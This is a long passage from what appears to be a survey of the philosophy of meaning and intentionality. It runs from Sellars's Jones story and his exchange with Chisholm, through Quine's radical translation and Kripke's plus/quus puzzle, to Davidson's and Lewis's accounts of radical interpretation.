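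The story of Jones is a fiction meant to show that people could have the concept of meaning before they had the concept of thinking. It is not a hypothesis about prehistory. If the story is coherent, "means" cannot be defined by "thinks", since the villagers understood "means" without understanding "thinks".

It also doesn't follow that speech came before thought. Ausonio Marras stresses in *On Sellars' Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity* that the claim is about what Sellars called the order of conceiving, not the order of being. People understood tables long before they understood atoms, even though there could be no tables without atoms. Similarly, the villagers' talk depended on their thoughts before anyone had conceived of thoughts.

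Tsuchiya observes in *Meaning and Intentionality* that Sellars and Chisholm both reject translating talk about the mind into talk about behaviour. Sellars wanted psychologists to introduce their concepts by way of observable behaviour, but he let them introduce some of them as parts of a theory, as Jones did, and a theoretical term need not be defined in terms of the evidence for it. Early in the 1956 essay, Sellars also denies that anyone can analyse facts about knowledge completely into other facts, whether about behaviour or experience. He calls the idea "a radical mistake" and compares it to the so-called naturalistic fallacy in ethics, the attempt to define "good" in terms of natural properties.

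### The letters of 1956

Chisholm and Sellars exchanged letters from July 1956 into the autumn, published as *Intentionality and the Mental* in *Concepts, Theories, and the Mind-Body Problem* (1958), edited by Herbert Feigl, Michael Scriven and Grover Maxwell. Chisholm began by asking whether a sentence means that p because it expresses a thought about p, or whether the explanation runs the other way. He held the first view and took Sellars to hold the second. He wrote that on either view something has a "funny" characteristic that physics has no use for, and that it is more plausible to attribute this characteristic to living things than to noises and marks.

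In August he set out his position in seven theses:

1. Thoughts are intentional.
2. Linguistic entities, such as sentences, are intentional too.
3. Nothing else is intentional.
4. Thoughts would be intentional even if there were no linguistic entities.
5. If there were no thoughts, linguistic entities would not be intentional.
6. Thoughts are therefore the source of intentionality, since nothing would be intentional if thoughts were not.
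7. Thoughts therefore have an important characteristic that nothing else has, which is Brentano's thesis.

Sellars could accept much of this. The marks "Hund" on a beach in a world without people would not mean dog, and Jones's own theory makes thoughts the causes of speech. But Sellars denied that the dependence of meaningful speech on thought settles how to explain the concept of meaning, just as the dependence of tables on atoms does not settle what "table" means. Jones introduced "thought" in a theory that used speech as a model, but he did not define it as a kind of speech, so Sellars was not simply reversing Chisholm's analysis either.

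They disagreed more directly about whether there could be thoughts without language. According to *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, people acquire the ability to think as they learn to speak, and can think silently only once they speak well. Chisholm considered it a baseless dogma that infants, mutes and animals can have no beliefs or desires until they can use language. Sellars's position is weaker here. Even if the villagers could have had the concept of meaning first, a dog's expectation of food does not seem to get its aboutness from anybody's speech. Sellars later made room for such cases in *Mental Events* (1981), which shares its title with a paper by Davidson. He described animals as having systems of representation but no language or logic.

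As for the funny characteristic, Sellars replied that "means" does not belong to the vocabulary for describing and explaining empirical facts. He took talk of meaning to be a separate kind of discourse, as distinct from description as prescribing and justifying are. On this view, neither words nor living things need an extra property for "means" to describe. Chisholm had anticipated this answer in his first letter, where he wrote that calling "means" nondescriptive made no difference, because Brentano could equally well call "is about" nondescriptive.

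The letters end without agreement. Chisholm mostly repeated his view of which notion was basic and did not show that the Jones story was incoherent. But Sellars said more about what people are not doing when they say that "Hund" means dog than about what they are doing.

### Dot quotes and three kinds of move

Sellars gave a fuller answer in *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), where he argues that to say what a word means is to classify it by its function. He simplifies at first by pretending that all thinking is thinking out loud, a pretence he calls verbal behaviourism. To think that it is raining is then to say so candidly, or to be about to say so. This resembles the villagers' outlook before Jones.

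To express the classification, Sellars invented a kind of quotation mark. Ordinary quotation marks pick out a word by its spelling. Dot quotes form a common noun that applies to any word, in any language, that does the job that the word between the dots does in ours. "'Rot' (in German) means red" then becomes:

"Rot"s (in German) are •red•s.

French "rouge"s are •red•s as well, and so are English "red"s. English "rot"s, which are about decay, are not. The sentence "French 'rouge's are •red•s" has the same form as "These pieces are pawns". A pawn can be wooden or ivory, and Sellars imagined Texans who play chess with cars as the pieces and counties as the squares. A piece is a pawn because of how players may move it, and a word is a •red• because of how speakers may use it.

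On this analysis, "means" is a special form of "is" or "are", so there is no need to find an object that a word is related to by meaning. "'Und' means and" becomes "'Und's (in German) are •and•s", which doesn't mention an object called Conjunction. The same analysis applies to thoughts once Jones has introduced them. If Dick thinks that it is raining, something occurs in him that is an •it is raining•, because its role in his thinking is like the role of those words in our speech.

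Three kinds of move make up these roles. Some go from perception to words, as when a speaker looks at a ripe tomato and says "That is red". Others go from words to words. A speaker may go from "That is red" to "That is coloured" but not to "That is green all over". The third kind goes from words to action, as when a speaker says "I will now raise my hand" and then raises it. The word "red" contributes to these moves in statements like "The light is red, so I will now stop". The role of "und" lies almost entirely in moves from words to words, because no sight or sound prompts a speaker to say "und" in the way that a ripe tomato prompts a speaker to say "red".

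A word's role depends on the rules of its language as well as on what people do with it. When Karl says "Hund" in front of a fox, he breaks a rule of German. But if Karl had to understand the rules of German and intend to follow them, he would need thoughts about words before his words could mean anything. To avoid this, Sellars distinguished rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969) gives the example that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. The clock does not itself obey this rule, but the people in charge of it have to make sure it chimes on time. Similarly, children ought to say "red" when they see red things, and their parents teach them to by encouraging some responses and correcting others. The children's behaviour comes to fit the rule because there is a rule, even before they can understand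 it.

This explains how a child can join a community that already has rules. But the parents have to know what the child ought to say, so it is harder to see how any community got its first rules. Ruth Millikan, who studied with Sellars, looked for the relevant standards in natural selection.

Hilary Putnam raised a different difficulty in 1973, when he presented the Twin Earth example in a conference comment on this paper. The word "water" seems to enter into the same three kinds of move on both planets, although it is about different liquids. Sellars can reply that moves from perception to words begin with the things perceived, H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. But then nobody can discover a word's full role by examining only speakers and what they say.

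### Whether sameness of role is a semantic notion

A person can know that two words have the same role without knowing what either means. A Japanese speaker who knows no European languages might learn from a linguist that German "rot" has the same role as English "red", and still not know that they are colour words. "'Rot' means red" therefore cannot amount to "'Rot' has the same role as 'red'". Sellars has a good answer to this problem. "'Rot' means red" uses the word "red", whereas the linguist only mentions it. Only someone who can use "red" can understand the noun "•red•", and if they learn that "rot"s are •red•s, they know what "rot" means.

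The answer falls short if the aim is to reduce meaning to something else. The noun "•red•" uses a sample to identify a role without describing it, just as "the colour of this tomato" identifies a colour without explaining what colour is. A reduction needs a description of the role, and Sellars's descriptions of the three kinds of move contain words such as "appropriate" and "valid". Logicians usually explain a valid inference as one that cannot lead from truths to a falsehood, and "true" is a semantic word. He could instead state the permitted moves in terms of strings, for instance that a speaker may go from "This is red" to "This is coloured". That would remove the semantic words but keep "may". Sellars has explained semantic vocabulary by normative vocabulary, the words for what is permitted, required or correct, and it is a further question whether anyone can explain the normative words.

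Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never makes clear what these moves and transitions are, and the complaint seems fair. A speaker who sees a ripe tomato may say many things, or nothing, and it is not obvious what makes "That is red" the move that counts towards the meaning of "red".

"Same role" is also vague. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, and neither has exactly the role of English "blue". Sellars let the standard of similarity vary with the purpose of the classification, as translators do. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in *Holism* (1992) that theories of this kind face a problem of principle. If every inference a person would make with "red" is part of its role, hardly any two people mean the same by it. If only some are, someone has to say which, and the natural answer is those that hold in virtue of what "red" means. Appealing to similarity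 reduces the problem, but two roles are similar only in some respects, and someone still has to say which ones count.

Readers disagree about how far this makes Sellars a behaviourist. Chisholm took him to treat statements of meaning as shorthand for statements about behaviour and dispositions to behave. Others have placed him so far from behaviourism that talk about behaviour could not even be an adequate basis for understanding talk about meaning. Chisholm's reading is hard to reconcile with the Jones story, in which Sellars adds semantic vocabulary to the villagers' vocabulary for behaviour and does not define it in behavioural terms. But the facts that give a word its role are mostly public facts about how people respond, infer, act and correct each other. So one can read Sellars as rejecting a behaviourist account of what "means" means, while accepting something close to a behaviourist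 account of what makes it true that "rot" means red.

Marras describes the speech on which Jones models thoughts as intelligent or "nonparroting", and whether this middle position is stable depends on what "nonparroting" means. A parrot can say "It is raining" when it rains. If what it lacks is a thought, the concept of meaningful speech depends on the concept of thought, and Chisholm was right. Sellars has to say instead that the parrot lacks the rest of the pattern, because it does not go on to say that the ground will be wet or withdraw the remark when it sees a sprinkler. Sellars answered Marras's criticisms in print in 1973 and reprinted substantial parts of that reply in the 1974 paper.

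### Meaning talk as prescription

If the role of a word consists in what speakers may and must do with it, a statement of meaning might itself be partly a prescription. Robert Brandom developed this idea furthest, in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He describes conversation as a practice of keeping score, in which hearers track each speaker's commitments and entitlements. Someone who says "That is red" takes on a commitment to "That is coloured" and loses any entitlement to "That is green all over". On his account, speakers have states with content because they take part in this practice. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things takes on no commitments, since it treats nothing as following from what it utters. For Brandom, semantic vocabulary lets people state the rules they already follow in keeping score.

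Brandom does not try to explain the rules in nonnormative terms. Scorekeepers treat certain moves as correct, but he denies that this makes the moves correct, since the whole community can be wrong. Each scorekeeper distinguishes what is correct from what others take to be correct from his or her own point of view. Critics can reasonably ask what makes one scorekeeper right when two disagree, and Brandom offers no neutral position from which to answer.

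Mark Lance and John O'Leary-Hawthorne argue in *The Grammar of Meaning* (1997) that claims about meaning are themselves normative. Suppose an English electrician asks what "rot" means on a German wiring diagram. The answer "red" predicts how Germans will behave, but it also tells the electrician how to treat the label and licenses the inferences that go with "red". If the answer is wrong and causes a fire, the electrician can blame the person who gave it. But "green" would have been the wrong advice, presumably because of how Germans use "rot". So even if the claim is a prescription, facts about use still have to justify it.

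Allan Gibbard combined the normative view with expressivism, the view that some statements express a state other than a belief about how things are. He holds that thinking one ought to do something is, roughly, planning to do it. In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), he argues that claims about what a word means imply claims about which sentences its user ought to accept, given their evidence. On this view, someone who says that Karl's "Hund" means dog expresses, in part, a plan for what to accept if in Karl's position. The plan includes rejecting "Das ist ein Hund" when there is good evidence that the animal is a fox.

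Expressivists have to explain sentences such as "If 'Hund' means dog, the notice on the gate is a warning." People can say this without deciding what "Hund" means, so they are not expressing a plan about it. Gibbard's solution uses pairs (w, h), where w is a complete way the world could be and h is a complete plan for every circumstance. The content of a judgement is the set of pairs it leaves open. If A is the set for "'Hund' means dog" and B the set for "The notice is a warning", the conditional rules out only the pairs in A but not in B. Logic works as usual, and someone can accept the conditional without accepting either part. The construction assumes that plans can be inconsistent with each other as beliefs can, and critics have pressed expressivists to explain why.

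Gibbard's view concerns the concept of meaning. He allows that the property this concept picks out may be natural, much as the everyday concept of water picks out H2O. A person can accept his account and still look for the natural facts that make "Hund" mean dog.

Anandi Hattiangadi, whose later work with Schoubye denies that chatbots' outputs are meaningful, attacks a premise that these theories share. In *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007), she accepts that if "horse" means horse, it is correct to apply it to horses and incorrect to apply it to cows. But "correct" means only that the word is true of the thing, so it does not follow that anyone ought to speak correctly. A man who lies to a murderer to send him the wrong way says something false, but he uses his words with their ordinary meanings and does what he ought to do. This example counts against the idea that meaning alone obliges people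 to say certain things. It counts less against Gibbard, whose "ought" governs which sentences to accept, because the man does not accept the sentence he says.

### Whether denying facts about content undermines itself

Paul Boghossian's *The Status of Content* (1990) raises a problem for anyone who goes further and says that there are no facts about content. One such view, an error theory, is that all statements attributing content are false. If they are, no sentence has a truth condition (a condition that must hold for it to be true), including the sentence that states the error theory. That sentence therefore cannot be true.

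Nonfactualism is the subtler view that statements of meaning do not even try to state facts. Saul Kripke's "sceptical solution" to a puzzle about rules, which he found in Wittgenstein, is often read in this way. Boghossian argues that the view requires truth to be a genuine property and also implies that it is not one:

1. Whether a sentence is true depends on what its truth condition is and on whether that condition holds.
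2. If no fact settles what a sentence's truth condition is, no fact settles whether the sentence is true, and "true" does not stand for a genuine property.
3. The nonfactualist says that statements of meaning, unlike ordinary statements of fact, have no truth conditions.
4. This contrast makes sense only if "true" stands for a genuine property. If calling a sentence true were just a way of endorsing it, people could call any meaningful statement true, including a statement of meaning.

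Michael Devitt replied in *Transcendentalism about Content* (1990) that this begs the question, because Boghossian describes his opponents' view in the vocabulary they want to give up. Paul Churchland had already mocked similar arguments in 1981 by imagining a believer in vital spirit who tells a sceptic that without it the sceptic would be dead and unable to deny it. The parody has some force, but biologists could eventually explain life without vital spirit, whereas people who deny that there is any content have yet to explain in other terms what they are doing when they assert their theory and others reject it.

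Nonfactualists can also avoid step 3 by drawing the contrast without the word "true". Gibbard can say that a statement of meaning expresses a plan, at least in part, and that an ordinary factual statement expresses only a belief. He can then let people call both kinds of statement true, in the sense that calling a sentence true is just endorsing it. This escapes the contradiction, but "plan" and "belief" are intentional words, and he has to treat statements about plans and beliefs the same way he treats statements of meaning.

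The argument does not directly undermine Sellars's view, because he never denied that "'Rot' means red" is true, only that it reports a relation between a word and a thing. On his 1974 analysis, the statement puts German "rot"s in the same class as English "red"s. That classification can be right or wrong, as long as something determines which role the German word has.

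## Whether behaviour fixes what words mean

How people are disposed to use a word is the obvious candidate for what gives it its role. W. V. Quine and Saul Kripke both argued that such dispositions do not settle what words mean. Donald Davidson and David Lewis thought that non-semantic facts could settle much more if we also assume that speakers are mostly rational and mostly right.

### Translating from scratch

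In *Word and Object*, Quine imagines a linguist who has to translate a language no outsider knows, without an interpreter. He calls this radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations rather than just wait for remarks, because a speaker who has just said the word for "rabbit" will rarely add the word for "animal", although it applies too.

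The linguist must therefore work out which responses mean yes and no. Suppose speakers answer either "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist can repeat a speaker's remark back to him, and whichever word usually follows probably means "yes". This is a working guess, which the linguist can drop if the rest of the translation goes badly.

Quine then defines a substitute for meaning in terms of sensory stimulation, such as a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a few seconds. A stimulation σ belongs to a sentence's affirmative stimulus meaning for a speaker if and only if there is another stimulation σ′ such that the speaker would dissent from the sentence if asked it after σ′, and then assent if asked it again after σ. The negative stimulus meaning is the same with assent and dissent exchanged, and the stimulus meaning is the pair of them. "Gavagai" translates as "Rabbit" if the two sentences have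 roughly the same stimulus meaning for their speakers.

What prompts the speakers to assent to "Gavagai?" will seldom exactly match what prompts the linguist to assent to "Rabbit?" Suppose a local fly hovers near rabbits. The speakers may assent to "Gavagai?" when they see a movement in the grass with the fly above it, while the linguist, who has never heard of the fly, would not assent to "Rabbit?" Quine denies that any experiment could show whether the fly is part of what "Gavagai" means or, as one would like to say, only something the speakers know about rabbits, when everyone in the community has that knowledge.

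The linguist can also identify some logical words. Adding a word for "not" to a short sentence makes speakers dissent where they had assented, and assent where they had dissented. But even a perfect match between the sentences "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" does not show that the word "gavagai" applies to rabbits. It might apply to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to parts still attached to them. A rabbit is in view exactly when a stage of one is, and exactly when some attached part is, so the same stimulations would prompt assent in each case. Pointing does not help either, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part.

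The linguist could try asking whether this gavagai is the same as the one a minute ago, but would first need a translation of "is the same as". One manual of translation translates a certain native phrase as "is the same as", so the speaker's "Evet" shows that a single rabbit has been there all along. A rival manual translates the phrase as "is a stage of the same animal as", so the same answer shows that two stages belong to one rabbit. Each manual makes up for its odd translation of one word with an odd translation of another.

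Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everyone's speech dispositions and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. The rabbit example supports only a weaker claim, because sentences about rabbits and sentences about rabbit stages are mostly true in the same circumstances. Quine thought that translations of sentences far from observation, such as "Neutrinos lack mass", could differ even in truth value. He offered no actual pair of manuals, and explained that producing a rival for a known language would mean doing the entire work of translation twice.

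Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that even the rabbit alternatives are hard to maintain when words combine. If "gavagai" applies to attached rabbit parts, speakers should assent to "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot, but presumably they do not. The translator can retranslate the speakers' word for "white" as "part of a white animal", but speakers also apply that word to eggs and clouds, so the manual soon needs special clauses. Quine could accept all this, because he held that a manual's simplicity is convenient for the translator but is not evidence of what the speakers mean.

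### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits a rival equally well, though one of the two may still be true. Translation is indeterminate if there is no fact about which of two equally well-supported translation manuals is correct. Chomsky (1969), in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, objected that Quine had shown only underdetermination, which affects every science. Physicists go beyond their data and adopt a tentative theory, and Chomsky saw no reason why linguists should not do the same.

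Quine (1968), in *Replies*, agreed that all possible observations underdetermine physics too, but called the indeterminacy of translation "parallel but additional". According to Quine, even if we accepted current physics and knew the whole truth about nature, including everything unobservable and everything in the future, we would have settled every question in physics but not which translation manual is right. Peterson (2022), in *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination*, similarly summarises the Quinean reply as saying that some fact makes a merely underdetermined scientific theory true or false, whether or not anyone can know it, while there is no such fact in the semantic cases.

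This explains what Quine meant but does not prove him right. The "gavagai" argument shows at most that dispositions to speak do not determine which translation manual is correct, and the whole truth about nature also includes facts about the speakers' brains and histories. Quine left these out because children learn a language from what other people can observe, so he thought that nothing hidden from observers could be part of what its words mean. He granted that a bilingual might have a scheme of translation somewhere in the nerves, but pointed out that another bilingual could have a different scheme and speak both languages in the same way. This makes the neural difference irrelevant to meaning only if people who speak alike must mean the same thing, which Chomsky would dispute.

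The indeterminacy also extends to beliefs. Robert Kirk noticed that two linguists with rival manuals would disagree in English about what the speaker had said, so their speech dispositions would differ after all. Quine conceded that he had to exempt reports of what people say and believe. He agreed with Gilbert Harman that such reports about foreigners are true or false only relative to a choice of manual. If so, nobody can settle what the speaker's words mean by first finding out what he believes.

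### Plus and quus

Quine's linguist observes speakers from outside, while Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) also allows a speaker to search her own mind. The book presents Wittgenstein's argument, in Kripke's words, "as it struck Kripke". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes this phrase to explain why many philosophers discuss the argument separately from whether Wittgenstein held it.

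Suppose that Nadia has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past she used "+" for a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus give the same answer for every sum Nadia has done, such as 56 for 20 and 36. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if she meant quus, she should now answer 5 to go on using "+" as before. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, presents the sceptic as asking what makes Nadia so sure that she meant plus. The sceptic does not dispute that 68 plus 57 is 125. Kripke further claims that if even someone who knew everything about Nadia could find no fact that made it true that she meant plus, then there is no such fact.

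Nadia never told herself that 68 + 57 is 125. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as saying that the idea is to apply the same function as before, and asking "who is to say what function this was?" She might answer that she learned a rule: count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which is to count a heap in the usual way unless it came from joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is "5". Mental pictures and feelings don't help, because they too need interpreting before they require any particular answer to 68 + 57. The simplicity of plus doesn't help either. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what she meant, but the sceptic wants to know what fact either hypothesis describes.

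A more promising answer is that Nadia was disposed to say "125", even though nobody had asked. Kripke makes three objections to explaining meaning by such dispositions:

- Dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Nadia would die before she had read them. A function that matches plus for every pair she could manage, and gives 5 for all others, fits her dispositions as well as plus does.
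- They include dispositions to make mistakes. If Nadia regularly forgets to carry, she will answer 115 to 68 + 57. On a simple dispositional theory, she would then mean a function whose value for these numbers is 115, and her answer would be correct.
- They concern what she will say. What she meant by "+" is supposed to settle what she should say, whether or not she says it.

Chisholm made the same objection about mistakes against Carnap, using the example of the German speaker and the fox. Kripke thought the gap between "will" and "should" mattered most, but its importance depends on how strongly one interprets "should". If Hattiangadi is right that meaning plus by "+" only makes 125 the correct answer, without obliging anyone to give it, a theory of dispositions has less to explain, though it must still explain why 125 is correct and 115 is not.

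### When a machine malfunctions

Kripke considers the reply that Nadia could build a machine that computes the function she meant by "+", or point to an existing one. The machine's answer to 68 + 57 would then show which answer is correct.

He asks what "the machine" stands for in this reply. It could stand for a program written on paper, but the program consists of symbols, and the sceptic can give them a nonstandard interpretation, as he did with "+". It could also stand for an abstract program, a mathematical object that yields 125. But another such object yields 5, which leaves the question of what makes the first the one that Nadia had in mind.

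The remaining possibility is the physical machine itself. But like Nadia it is finite, and some numbers are too long for it to take in, so its behaviour fits many functions that differ only on those numbers. Physical machines also break. Gears slip and wires melt, and the machine then gives answers that nobody wants to count as values of the function it computes. Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism* that whether these answers are malfunctions depends on which program the machine is running, which is what we were trying to establish. The answer 5 is an error if the machine is adding but correct if it is quadding, in which case 125 would be the error.

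According to Kripke, people decide whether a machine is malfunctioning by asking what its designer intended. If the designer had relied on a gear slipping at a certain point, the machine would be working perfectly when it slipped. He concluded that whether and when a machine malfunctions is well defined only relative to a program that the designer stipulates, and is not a property of the machine as a physical object. But the designer has to mean something by the program, so the machine cannot explain what it is to mean something.

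An adding circuit shows the same thing. Suppose it stores each number in eight binary digits, so it can represent only 0 to 255. If someone uses it to add 200 and 100, it shows 44, because the count returns to 0 after 255. For a shopkeeper who wants totals, the circuit has failed. For a programmer who wants arithmetic modulo 256, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, 44 is right. The circuit's wiring and its dispositions to produce outputs are the same in both cases. A related problem arises when researchers give rival explanations of one neural network.

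Kripke directed this argument partly at functionalism, the view that mental states are functional states like those of a computer. John P. Burgess traces part of the problem to the word "function", which the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines as an activity or purpose "natural to or intended for a person or thing". Turning 200 and 100 into 44 is part of the eight-bit circuit's natural activity, but the circuit's intended purpose may be to find totals. A functionalist who wants to allow for malfunction without mentioning anyone's intentions needs another standard of correct operation.

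Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) suggests one such standard, in an example that does not mention Kripke. A certain state of the Texas Instruments 58C calculator is that of having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what the state causes in calculators of that model. If a 58C leaves the factory with a defect that gives the state different effects, Lewis holds that a calculator in that state still has that number in register 17, since that is the best interpretation of the state in 58Cs generally.

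This lets us say that one calculator has gone wrong without consulting its designer, but it cannot settle whether the eight-bit circuit makes mistakes if every circuit of its kind gives 44. It also depends on how we choose the kind, since we could group the defective calculator with others that have the same defect. Lewis accepted that when different groupings give conflicting interpretations and nothing favours one of them, the content is indeterminate. Kripke's argument is therefore strong against anyone who looks only at a single machine's present physical make-up, but it leaves open whether a machine's or an organ's history could supply the standard of correctness.

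### The sceptical solution and its rivals

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about Nadia makes it true that she means plus, but explains why people may still say that she does. Like expressivists, he asks when people are entitled to make such statements and what use they are, rather than looking for a fact that the statements describe. Others say that Nadia means plus once her answers have matched their own often enough, and perhaps once she has explained any odd ones. They then trust her in new cases. A grocer who believes that his customer means plus by "plus" expects that they will agree on the bill. If Nadia started answering 5, people would stop saying that she meant plus.

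On this view, a person considered entirely apart from a community cannot mean anything, because "she is right" would amount to no more than "it seems right to her". Other people provide a check, but the community has also done only finitely many sums, and if her past use doesn't rule out quus, neither does the community's. Wright (1984) likewise held that agreement could support a "thinner" notion of correctness, but that the community ultimately fares no better than the solitary speaker. Kripke can reply that he never offered the community's dispositions as the fact that constitutes meaning. But the solution then has to treat "people agree with Nadia" as a plain fact. To agree with her, people must give the same answer, and that involves more than making the same noise.

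Other philosophers tried to repair the dispositional theory by appealing to ideal conditions. They suggested that Nadia means plus by "+" because she would give the sum of any two numbers if she had enough memory, time and attention. Kripke objected that nobody knows what she would do with a brain large enough to handle numbers of any size, and that she might go mad. If the ideal conditions are those in which she can carry out what she means by "+", the theory assumes what it should explain.

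Jerry Fodor answered in 1990 that scientists routinely rely on idealisations without knowing everything that would happen if those idealisations held. The ideal gas law describes molecules that take up no space, and nobody needs a full account of such a world to use it. Simon Blackburn had pointed out in 1984 that even a fragile glass has dispositions for endlessly many possible blows. These replies deal fairly well with finitude, but mistakes are harder to explain. Blackburn suggested also looking at how speakers are disposed to correct themselves, and Nadia would probably withdraw 115 if she did the sum again. But people can go wrong twice, or talk themselves out of a right answer. Boghossian argued in 1989 that no one can list the conditions under which people are free from error without mentioning their other beliefs, since almost any false belief can produce a mistake. Chisholm had found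 the same problem in the case of Jones and his aunt.

A different reply is that meaning plus is a primitive fact, which no other kind of fact constitutes. Kripke admitted that this reply might be irrefutable but called it desperate, because it leaves mysterious how a finite state of mind could settle the answers to infinitely many sums. Boghossian defended it by arguing that the sceptic had refuted only attempts to reduce meaning to something else. Philosophers do not ask why facts about electric charge must consist in facts of another sort, so it is fair to ask why facts about meaning must. But unlike charge, meaning belongs to physical creatures that came to have it through learning and evolution. Someone who takes it as primitive must explain why it depends so closely on their brains and surroundings.

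### Solving for beliefs and meanings together

Quine and Kripke ask what words mean. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) starts from the fact that what a person says depends on both what the words mean and what the person believes. If a man sincerely says "Es regnet", he may mean that it is raining and believe that it is, or he may mean that it is snowing and mistake the rain for snow. An interpreter who knew either what he believes or what he means could work out the other, but a radical interpreter knows neither and has to work out both.

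Davidson's evidence is which sentences the man holds true, and when. To make the problem solvable, he adds a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the man is mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. If the man holds "Es regnet" true mainly when rain is falling near him, the charitable reading is that the sentence is true when it is raining there. Quine already had a weaker version, under which a translation is less likely to be good the more absurd the beliefs it attributes to people. Quine used it to criticise Chomsky for attributing absurd views to him.

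Davidson does not begin with purely non-semantic facts, because holding a sentence true is itself an attitude. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, begins with physical facts alone. He imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man, also called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, together with his physical history and what would cause what. These facts include that Karl's fingers moved along certain paths with certain forces, but not that he signed a cheque. From them we must work out what he believes and desires, first as we would express it and then as he would, and what his sentences mean. Lewis uses this all-knowing interpreter to ask how the physical facts determine the facts about belief, desire and meaning, not to propose a practical method.

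He proposed six constraints on a correct solution:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, or what we would in his place. Lewis allows for mistakes that we would also have made with Karl's evidence and training.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves.
- Truthfulness: his attitudes fit a convention of speaking truthfully. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants not to say it unless one is, and believes one is when he hears it.
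- Generativity: a finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: the sentences he is disposed to utter normally express things he believes.
- The triangle principle: he has the same beliefs whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's attitudes first, from everything Karl does and all the evidence he has had, and then work out what his words mean. Lewis thought Davidson's problem might have no definite solution simply because it left out so much of this information. The same complaint applies to Quine's linguist, who has only assent and dissent to go on.

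Lewis wanted to state the rationalization principle with decision theory, but he also needed charity because different probabilities and utilities can produce the same ranking of acts. In a standard version of the theory, the expected utility of an act a is EU(a) = Σ_s P(s)U(a, s), where P(s) is how probable Karl thinks the state s is and U(a, s) is how much he values the result of doing a in that state. Karl does the act with the highest expected utility. We can choose any positive number f(s) for each state, replace P(s) with P(s)f(s)/k, where k makes the new probabilities add up to one, and replace U(a, s) with U(a, s)/f(s). The f(s) cancels, so every act's expected utility becomes EU(a)/k and Karl's ranking of the acts stays the same.

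Suppose that Karl takes an umbrella. On one interpretation, he thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. Taking the umbrella is worth 6 to him if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, and leaving it is worth 0 and 8, so taking it has the higher expected value, 5 against 4. On a rival interpretation, he thinks the chance of rain is only one in five. Taking the umbrella is worth 15 in rain and 2.5 in dry weather, and leaving it is worth 0 and 5, so the expected values are again 5 and 4. If we rescale all his other values in the same way, the two interpretations agree about everything he would ever choose. But if a coin is worth the same to Karl in any weather on the original interpretation, it is worth four times as much to him in the rain as in the dry on the rival one. Karl's choices alone don't favour either interpretation, but charity counts against the rival one, because people do not normally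 have such desires and nothing in Karl's life explains them.

### Natural properties and perfect ties

Charity also helps against quus, since hardly anyone would want to quadd. But the sceptic can reinterpret our own attitudes too. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis therefore added a preference for natural properties. Things that share a natural property resemble one another in some real respect, as electrons do in their charge, while things that are either rabbits or made on a Tuesday do not. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it gives Nadia thoughts about natural properties and functions. Lewis thought adding was more natural than quadding.

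Perhaps the definition of quus looks more complicated because English has a short word for plus. Suppose another language has short words for quus and for a function that gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and their sum otherwise. Its speakers would define plus in two parts, as quus when both numbers are below 57 and as the other function otherwise. Lewis answers that naturalness does not depend on anyone's language. "Natural" in this sense is not a semantic word, so the proposal does not reintroduce what it is supposed to explain. It does require people to accept that some properties are more natural than others regardless of how anyone describes them, and it is less clear that this ranking includes arithmetic functions than that electric charge ranks high in it.

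Lewis admitted some indeterminacy. Quine's examples had convinced him that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what their parts mean, at least without some further constraint. He also expected cases in which no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises are equally good. But he would not accept that two perfect solutions could give Karl different beliefs. If anyone showed that the constraints allowed this, he wrote, it would prove "that we have not yet found all the constraints". This is reasonable if people's ordinary understanding of belief is richer than any list so far. But it also means no example of two such solutions could count against him. He had said that the constraints must come from common sense, and a constraint that philosophers add only to break a tie may not have been part of what anyone meant by "belief".

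### Whether constraints state what content is

One can state a fact by giving a set of constraints, without spelling the fact out. "The positive number whose square is 2" identifies one number, although nobody could write out all its decimals. Similarly, one could say that Karl believes that snow is white if and only if the interpretation that best satisfies the constraints, given the physical facts, assigns him that belief. Lewis thought that one can state Karl's beliefs in the language of physics, broadly understood, which is a stronger claim than that they supervene on the physical facts.

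Whether such a condition avoids intentional vocabulary depends on the constraints. "Belief" and "desire" need not be a problem if Lewis's functional definitions of them work. Nor is "rational" a problem if it only means maximising expected utility, which is arithmetic. Charity is harder to state without intentional vocabulary because it compares Karl's beliefs with ours, and the physical facts about Karl do not include what we believe. In Lewis's more careful version, some common method of learning from experience would lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. One could remove the reference to us by specifying the method as a function from histories of sensory input to probabilities. But countless such functions would make Karl insane, and the obvious way to pick out the right ones is to call them reasonable, which is a normative word. Sellars's account of roles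 also ended with normative words.

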